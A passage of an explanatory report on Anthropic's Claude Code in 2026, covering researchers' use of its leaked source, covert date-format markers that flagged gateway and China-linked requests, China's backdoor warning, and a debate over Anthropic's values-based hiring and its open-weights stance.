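Researchers made different choices about whether to use the leaked source. An academic survey of thirteen coding agents, which *Harness Engineering* discusses as the closest related work, left Claude Code out because Anthropic had not published its code. *Harness Engineering* included it, using what it calls "a circulated source snapshot" from March 2026. The paper describes the snapshot as coming from the same exposure that produced Claw Code, so it was the leaked source.

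The snapshot let the researchers describe details that ordinary users would struggle to see. For example, Claude Code can run several file searches at once but makes its edits one at a time. It treats every tool as unsafe to run alongside others unless a programmer has marked it as safe, so forgetting to mark one slows the program instead of damaging files. Claude Code also loads the descriptions of some of its 43 tools only when they are needed, which saves space in the model's context.

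The paper calls Claude Code "the reference others copy". By July, Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks (commands that run automatically) and could import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. Another agent, OpenHands, could read Claude Code's plugins.

Competitors could have copied Claude Code's hook names and plugin format without the leak, because customers need to know the names to use the hooks and plugin authors need to know the format. They also had a commercial reason to copy them, since developers can switch tools more easily if their old settings still work. An outsider would find it much harder to detect anything competitors took from the hidden parts of the program.

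The leaked code also became outdated quickly. By July Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, and the researchers warned that that version might differ from their snapshot. They could compare April and July versions of other agents line by line, but had no newer source for Claude Code.

Not every paper that mentions the leak used the code. In *SDAD*, a report on how to plan software that AI agents will write, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) cited Claude Code as an example of how large such a product can become. They took its size from press coverage and declined to estimate how much of it an AI had written.

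### The hidden markers

On 30 June a developer known as Thereallo revealed that Claude Code had been secretly marking some of its requests. Thereallo found this by reverse-engineering a current version of the program, not by reading the leak.

The check ran only if a user had set Claude Code to send its requests somewhere other than directly to Anthropic. Schmalbach, in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, wrote that this could be a company's own gateway or a business reselling access to Claude. The program compared the address with a hidden list of AI companies, resellers and other services, and checked the computer's time zone. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, explained that the program then altered the sentence that tells Claude today's date.

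| What Claude Code found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| A Chinese time zone | "2026-06-30" became "2026/06/30" |
| A Chinese or listed address with no link to a Chinese AI lab | The apostrophe in "Today's" became a curved one |
| A link to a Chinese AI lab only | The apostrophe became a second lookalike character |
| Both a Chinese or listed address and a link to a Chinese AI lab | The apostrophe became a third lookalike character |

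With the ordinary apostrophe, this gave eight possible combinations. A person would hardly notice the difference between the characters, but a computer can detect it. The marker was in the instructions to the model, so it would still reach Anthropic when a reseller forwarded the request, unless the reseller had rewritten the text.

Shihipar confirmed that the code existed and called it an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said Anthropic had since found stronger protections and had been planning to remove the code. According to the website Noqta, Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.197, at the start of July, without mentioning this in its list of changes. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) reported that no release notes had mentioned the markers while they were in use either.

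It is unclear whether the leaked version contained the code. Shihipar dated the experiment to March, but Clubic and 屠 both wrote that the code had been in the program since April. If they were right, even someone who read the entire leak could not have found it.

A week later, a Chinese regulator warned of a "security backdoor" in some versions of Claude Code, CBS News reported in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. China also alleged that the program spied on businesses and tracked users' locations, according to *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that Anthropic defended its conduct as a security necessity and said it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code.

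The markers Thereallo described showed Anthropic roughly where a request might have come from. "Backdoor" is too strong a word for them, because a backdoor normally gives somebody hidden access to a computer. The complaint about tracking is fairer, because a time zone is a clue to location and the program reported it without telling the user. Anthropic's reply did not answer that complaint, because it explained why the company might want to detect users in China but not why it had hidden the check from everyone else whose requests went through a gateway.

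If Claude Code had been open source, customers could have objected to the markers in April instead of July, but resellers would also have known exactly what to remove. Anthropic could have published the harness and looked for suspicious traffic on its servers instead. That method is less likely to catch a careful reseller, but it does not require hiding anything in software on a customer's computer.

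### Still closed in October

Anthropic did not make the code open source. In late October 2026, its *Legal and compliance* page still placed Claude Code under the company's own terms, and businesses that offered it inside their products could not modify it. The leak also did not stop Anthropic from seeking public investors. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before selling shares to the American public.

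Anthropic also kept the rule behind the OpenCode dispute, which barred outside developers from letting customers sign in to their tools with a Claude subscription. It reserved the right to enforce the rule "without prior notice", as it had done in January.

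## The interview story and the argument over Anthropic's hiring

While developers argued about whether Anthropic should publish Claude Code, some also shared an old story about a job interview at the company. An anonymous candidate had first posted it on a developer forum, and Republic World retold it in *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online*.

The interview began with the candidate's past projects, infrastructure work and way of solving problems, then moved to open-source software and the philosophy of AI. The candidate said that better infrastructure and tools should ideally benefit all developers, not just one company, and thought this was uncontroversial. By this account, the recruiter reacted strongly and suggested that Anthropic was one of the few organisations taking the long-term risks of AI seriously.

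The candidate wrote, "I was genuinely culture/value shocked," and said the interview had felt more like a test of opinions than of skills. Anthropic rejected the candidate and advised them to "reflect" and perhaps get in touch again.

### Where the story came from

Republic World did not name the forum or anyone who had revived the story, and it gave no date for the interview. The original post may be *Anthropic HR Screen Interview Experience for Software Engineer Role* on 1Point3Acres, a site where job seekers compare interviews. Its summary describes a first call with HR about a job in infrastructure for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, and mentions open source and concerns about AI safety. These details fit Republic World's account, but the summary has no date and does not mention a rejection, so the match is uncertain.

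If the two accounts describe the same interview, the phrase "culture bias" in the headline may be misleading, because Anthropic has a separate culture interview and a candidate who failed a first call would not have reached it.

The date of the argument is clearer. Republic World wrote that reports of the leak had appeared "today" and, as Anthropic did in its statement, blamed a packaging issue. Fortune published that statement at about 18:15 UTC on 31 March, 15 minutes before midnight in India, so Republic World's article probably dates from 1 April, Indian time. But a journalist could have described the mistake that way without seeing the statement.

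Republic World mentioned the leak but not the copyright takedown, which was just beginning to affect developers. The leak alone apparently revived the story, although the takedown may have brought it more readers afterwards.

### How much the story proves

Anthropic had not responded to the candidate's claims when Republic World published them. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that the candidate's answer about open source caused the rejection. Another candidate may have done better on the technical questions or had more relevant experience.

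Another rejected applicant described a similar conversation in Exponent's *Data Scientist Interview Experience*. Anthropic's interviewer asked "very personal questions" and wanted to know the applicant's philosophy on deep topics. But the applicant thought they were rejected because of a technical round rather than this conversation.

The company's careers page, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, fits some parts of the story better than others.

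| The candidate's story | Anthropic's careers page |
|---|---|
| Anthropic advised the candidate to "reflect" | The company cannot give feedback on interviews |
| It suggested getting in touch again | Applicants can usually try again after 12 months |
| An answer in favour of sharing tools went badly | Applicants should put open-source contributions at the top of their résumé |
| The recruiter reacted strongly to the answer | Staff assume good intentions "even in disagreement" |

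The first difference does not prove the candidate wrong, because recruiters sometimes say more than they should and the policy may have changed since the interview. The advice about résumés is more useful evidence. A July 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Join the team* already included it, so the company did not add it in response to the argument. The request for open-source work makes it seem less likely that Anthropic would reject people for supporting open source, but does not rule it out. The older page asked for such work as "direct evidence of ability", so Anthropic could value a programmer's public code and still dislike the programmer's opinions about what the company itself should share.

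### Why people shared it that week

Republic World acknowledged that the interview and the leak were unrelated. But the leak had made people curious about Anthropic, and the story was about openness, which many of them were already debating. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic's lawyers had made OpenCode remove its Claude sign-in. Developers who resented that must have thought the recruiter's objection to sharing tools helped explain the company's behavior.

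The interview story was a weaker explanation than it seemed, because Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep Claude Code closed and recruiters do not decide which software a company publishes.

The recruiter's reported remark about risk also sounded worse after the leak. *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* quotes a Hacker News commenter who mocked the "safety-first AI lab" for failing to secure its own software releases. The commenter added, "But sure, let's trust them with AGI," referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks.

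### Does Anthropic hire for belief?

According to Republic World, some people who discussed the story argued that AI companies increasingly choose staff for their views on safety and control as well as their skills. Others replied that one interview cannot define a company's hiring, and that questions about AI ethics are now normal in the industry.

Anthropic is open about asking applicants what they value. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said it had held a culture interview "since day one", according to Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth*. She argued that a company should decide which qualities it wants and assess them as objectively as it can, because otherwise interviewers go by "vibes" and hire people who resemble themselves.

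A low score on Anthropic's culture interview can rule out an applicant who has passed every technical test, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese account of the process. Meyer's *Mission as Management* reports that interviewers must have worked at Anthropic for at least 30 days and completed training in its culture.

Applicants told The Information that the interview carried more weight and dealt more with ethics than its equivalent at other companies. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of people get through it unscathed. The engineer said that recruiters often ask a candidate's former colleagues and friends about the candidate's character. Some researchers described Anthropic's staff as "cultish".

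Anthropic does select for belief, at least to some extent. 虎嗅网 reports that applicants who discuss only everyday product risks, and not the larger dangers of AI, find it hard to pass. But it also says interviewers test whether applicants can question the company, and credit those who do it well. If that is right, disagreeing about who should benefit from Anthropic's tools should not have been enough to get an applicant rejected.

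In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, former employee Vendrov (2026) recalls one such disagreement, with a co-founder after his interviews had gone well. Vendrov argued that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied, "You're wrong there," and said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov later saw this as the moment he decided to join. He was writing from memory about events in 2022 and 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, so his account is weak evidence of how a recruiter might behave years later.

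In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* quoted an applicant whose interviewer had asked, in the culture interview, how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script. They also ask about a moral dilemma the applicant has faced.

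Someone on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, said they had told an interviewer that they would not be happy to see the shares fall to zero. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the person wrote.

It is unclear when Anthropic began asking this question. Two former employees told Axios that it had not always been part of the interview, and posts on Blind show that applicants were getting it in 2025. The company's interest in how its staff think about money predates the question. When Vendrov was joining, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done.

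Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that by August Anthropic was aiming to go public at a value of $2 trillion, which would make many of its employees rich. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly begun to worry that people were joining for the money. After the share sale, according to Fore, he was asking new hires to tell rival companies why they had turned those companies down.

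These questions support the complaint that Anthropic tests people's values. They don't support the complaint that it turns away supporters of open source, because none of the questions is about open source.

An employer with a mission can reasonably ask job candidates about money and ethics. If Anthropic might one day give up revenue for the sake of safety, it needs staff who would accept that decision. Rejecting someone for their views on how widely to share software would be harder to justify, because people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about that.

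Interviews may also be a poor measure of sincerity. Anthropic has tried to make applicants speak for themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that they had to write 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?" without AI, and 虎嗅网 says the company bans AI from all five rounds of interviews. But some applicants pay thousands of dollars for human coaching, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. Anyone who has read Blind also knows the share-price question may come up, and applicants give up nothing by answering nobly because they don't yet own shares.

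### Open-source tools and open-weight models

"Open source" in Republic World's headline phrase "support open source" can refer to ordinary software or to the weights of AI models. The candidate had talked about infrastructure and tools, which are ordinary software. Anthropic's best-known safety objections are to releasing the weights of powerful models, which the candidate does not seem to have proposed.

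Anthropic's record on tools is mixed. In 2024 it published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software, and Bun remained open source after Anthropic bought it. But it kept Claude Code closed, and its treatment of OpenCode convinced many developers that it was hostile to outside tools.

Critics often treat the two issues as one. On Hacker News in June, krackers agreed with another user that Anthropic was "the least generous with open-source", then compared companies' willingness to release model weights. krackers thought OpenAI kept its best models private for business rather than ideological reasons, since it had already published the weights of its gpt-oss family.

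Anthropic set out its position on weights the next month, during a dispute over Chinese models. A letter dated 24 July urged the American government not to restrict open-weight models. It had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that, among the companies building the most advanced models, only Anthropic had declined to sign.

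In a statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models "a public good" when they lack dangerous abilities. He worried that a developer cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them, and can do little to monitor or restrict their use. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

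The letter's supporters believed that open weights made safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helped defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop. The letter also argued, in a passage Willison quoted, that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anthropic's own leaks make a breach easier to believe, although no model weights leaked.

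Other critics suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. One critic quoted by The Next Web thought open weights conflicted with the company's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei denied that protecting the business had ever been his goal.

A Chinese commentator, 佘 (2026), was unconvinced, citing in *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸* a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately lobbied for limits on Chinese open models. If the report is right, it does not necessarily contradict Amodei. He had denied wanting a ban but openly supported measures against distillation that would affect some of the companies releasing those models.

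佘 also described a sarcastic reply from Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, who claimed to be looking forward to open-source releases of Nvidia's graphics drivers and Microsoft's Windows, since both companies had signed the letter. The point was fair, because a company can support open-weight models and still keep its most valuable software closed.

The candidate's work may have fallen between tools and models. If the post on 1Point3Acres is the original, the job was to build systems for training large models. Publishing those systems would not release a model, but it would help anyone with enough chips to train one, including the authoritarian governments that Amodei worries about. The candidate could have been making an ordinary remark about sharing tools, while the recruiter heard a proposal to spread a dangerous technology. This is only a guess, but it would explain the strong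 reaction even if Anthropic has no rule against hiring people who support open source.
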